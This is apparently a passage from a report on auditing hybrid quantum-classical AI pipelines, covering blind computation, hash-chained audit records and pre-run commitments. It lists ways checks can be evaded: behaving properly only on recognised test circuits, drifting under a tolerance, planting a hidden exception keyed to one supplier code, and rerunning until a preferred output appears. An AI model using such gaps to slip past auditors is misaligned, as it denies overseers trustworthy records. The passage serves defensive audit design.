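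*IQNN-CS* (2025), a paper on credit scoring, lists other adaptations of classical methods, including Q-LIME, which approximates how each input affects a single prediction. Gili and Bradshaw (2026), in *Inherent interpretability provides inherent value in quantum machine learning*, argue instead for designing quantum models whose mathematical structure guarantees certain behaviour. Such a structure might guarantee that the solvent circuit never gives a more toxic compound a better score.

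Explanations of individual answers can easily miss a hidden exception. If the exception is triggered by only one 40-bit supplier code, a random code has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching it. Every explanation may look reasonable until the auditor tests that code.

### Should verification replace inspection?

Regulators of classical systems expect to be able to look inside a computation if they have to, using logs, reruns or trusted inspectors. Looking inside a quantum computation is difficult, so regulators might rely on verification alone. Huizing Lemstra and Propp (2026) propose this in *Foundations for a Lens of Quantum Governance* for blind quantum computing, which hides the data and the algorithm from the server. They argue that inspecting a blind computation would destroy either its quantum states or the privacy it exists to protect.

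Under the principle that "verification replaces inspection", regulators would check that the protocol is sound but not look at what the computation contains. Statistical tests would replace reproducibility, and the infrastructure would enforce the rules. Responsibility for misuse would move from the server's owner towards clients, protocol designers and the law.

A passed check could be enough for rules that require a provider to deliver a correct result or keep a customer's data private. But many rules about AI depend on what was computed. A regulator that bans training on stolen medical records has to know what the training data was, and a correct blind run on stolen records passes the same tests as one on legal data. Huizing Lemstra and Propp ask how regulators could oversee AI training if the model, the data and the procedure are all hidden. They suggest building rules into the infrastructure,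 but don't explain how a server running a blind computation would detect a forbidden job.

A blind computation is also less closed than they imply. The client normally has the list of gates, the input and the secret keys as ordinary data, so a regulator can require the client to disclose them in confidence without handling a quantum state. The regulator needs at least some of this information anyway, because only someone with the keys can tell whether the server passed its tests.

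Enforcing some rules requires less disclosure. The server in a blind protocol learns the size of the computation, so it could enforce a size limit. A client could also commit to its circuit and training data with a hash, then give a zero-knowledge proof that all the data came from an approved list. Both methods need an exact rule, and nobody has an exact test for whether a trained model has a bad goal.

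Perrier (2021), in *Ethical Quantum Computing A Roadmap*, suggested working out how ethical requirements would apply to quantum computations before choosing a system of governance. Similarly, regulators should decide what they need to know about an AI system before they accept a protocol that hides it.

### Audit records for mixed pipelines

Even when the client discloses everything, an auditor needs a reliable record that connects the quantum result to the classical steps around it. *QCIVET* (Yeniaras and Karimov, 2026) describes a framework for keeping one. The framework divides the work into stages and records everything that determines each stage's behaviour, such as the software version, the machine, its calibration and any decision threshold.

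The software hashes each record together with the previous hash, so changing, adding or removing a record breaks the chain. An outside service keeps a copy of the hashes in case someone recomputes the entire chain. The software also compares measured averages with reference values at each quantum stage and stops the pipeline if the difference exceeds a tolerance.

| Fault | Does QCIVET catch it? |
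|---|---|
| Someone edits, adds or removes a record afterwards | Yes, because the hashes no longer match |
| Someone replaces the whole chain | Yes, by comparison with the outside copy |
| A measured average drifts beyond the tolerance | Yes, before the next stage starts |
| An average changes by less than the tolerance | No |
| The circuit changes in a way that the chosen measurements don't reveal | No |
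| The operator enters false information from the start | Only if it affects a measured average |
| The operator recognises a test circuit and runs only that one properly | No |

Yeniaras and Karimov showed that choosing too few measurements can miss a change to a circuit. One of their circuits turns a qubit that starts as 0 into a state with amplitudes of about 0.81 for 0 and 0.59 for 1. Adding a P gate multiplies the second amplitude by i. Direct measurement gives 0 about 65 per cent of the time in both cases. After a Hadamard gate, the original circuit gives 0 about 98 per cent of the time, but the altered one gives it only 50 per cent of the time. On a real IBM processor, the altered circuit looked almost normal in direct measurements, but the change was obvious once they used all three kinds of measurement. The full set of measurements grows as 4^n for n qubits, so in practice an operator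 has to choose a few for larger circuits.

The tolerance is also hard to set. Yeniaras and Karimov recommend 0.04 for this type of processor, based on simulations of noise. On the real machine, their correct circuit deviated by up to 0.074, so QCIVET would have rejected it. A wider tolerance would let more faults through, and small errors add up across the quantum stages of a pipeline. Ten stages that are each off by 0.05 could together be off by about 0.5.

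An unaltered record can still describe a bad decision. In one demonstration, an insider raises the threshold for a fraud alert from 0.65 to 0.95 after the system has recorded it, and a hash mismatch reveals the change. If the insider had entered 0.95 at the start, every hash would match, and only a person who read the record and understood the threshold would see the problem.

### What to fix and disclose before a run

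An auditor should have the operator commit to the following before the run, by giving a hash to an outside service and the contents to the auditor:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact question, who or what chose it, and the alternatives | The planner can't quietly leave out better options |
| The gates and trained angles, with the training data and goal | The auditor can look for hidden exceptions and rerun shortened circuits |
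| The input and the method of loading it | A correct circuit can't run on substituted data |
| The maximum number of runs and the rule for discarding results | The planner can't keep trying until it gets the output it prefers |
| The verification protocol, key length and permitted error | The operator can't switch to a weaker check after a failure |
| The points where the auditor may stop the circuit, and what to measure there | Nobody can select only the measurements that look reassuring |
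| The decision that depends on the answer, and who must approve it | A correct answer can't authorise more than the overseers intended |

The auditor keeps its keys and random choices secret. The operator should log every call to the quantum computer, including the ones whose results it discards.

Companies may resist disclosing this much. Gasparini and Iacopetta, who work for a quantum computing company, withheld their model's exact gates to protect intellectual property, so outsiders can't repeat their shortened runs. Companies could protect trade secrets and still allow the reruns by disclosing such details confidentially to the auditor. For the solvent planner, the auditor could also run the circuit on compounds already known to be dangerous, with a range of supplier codes, before anyone relies on the circuit's output for compound 17.
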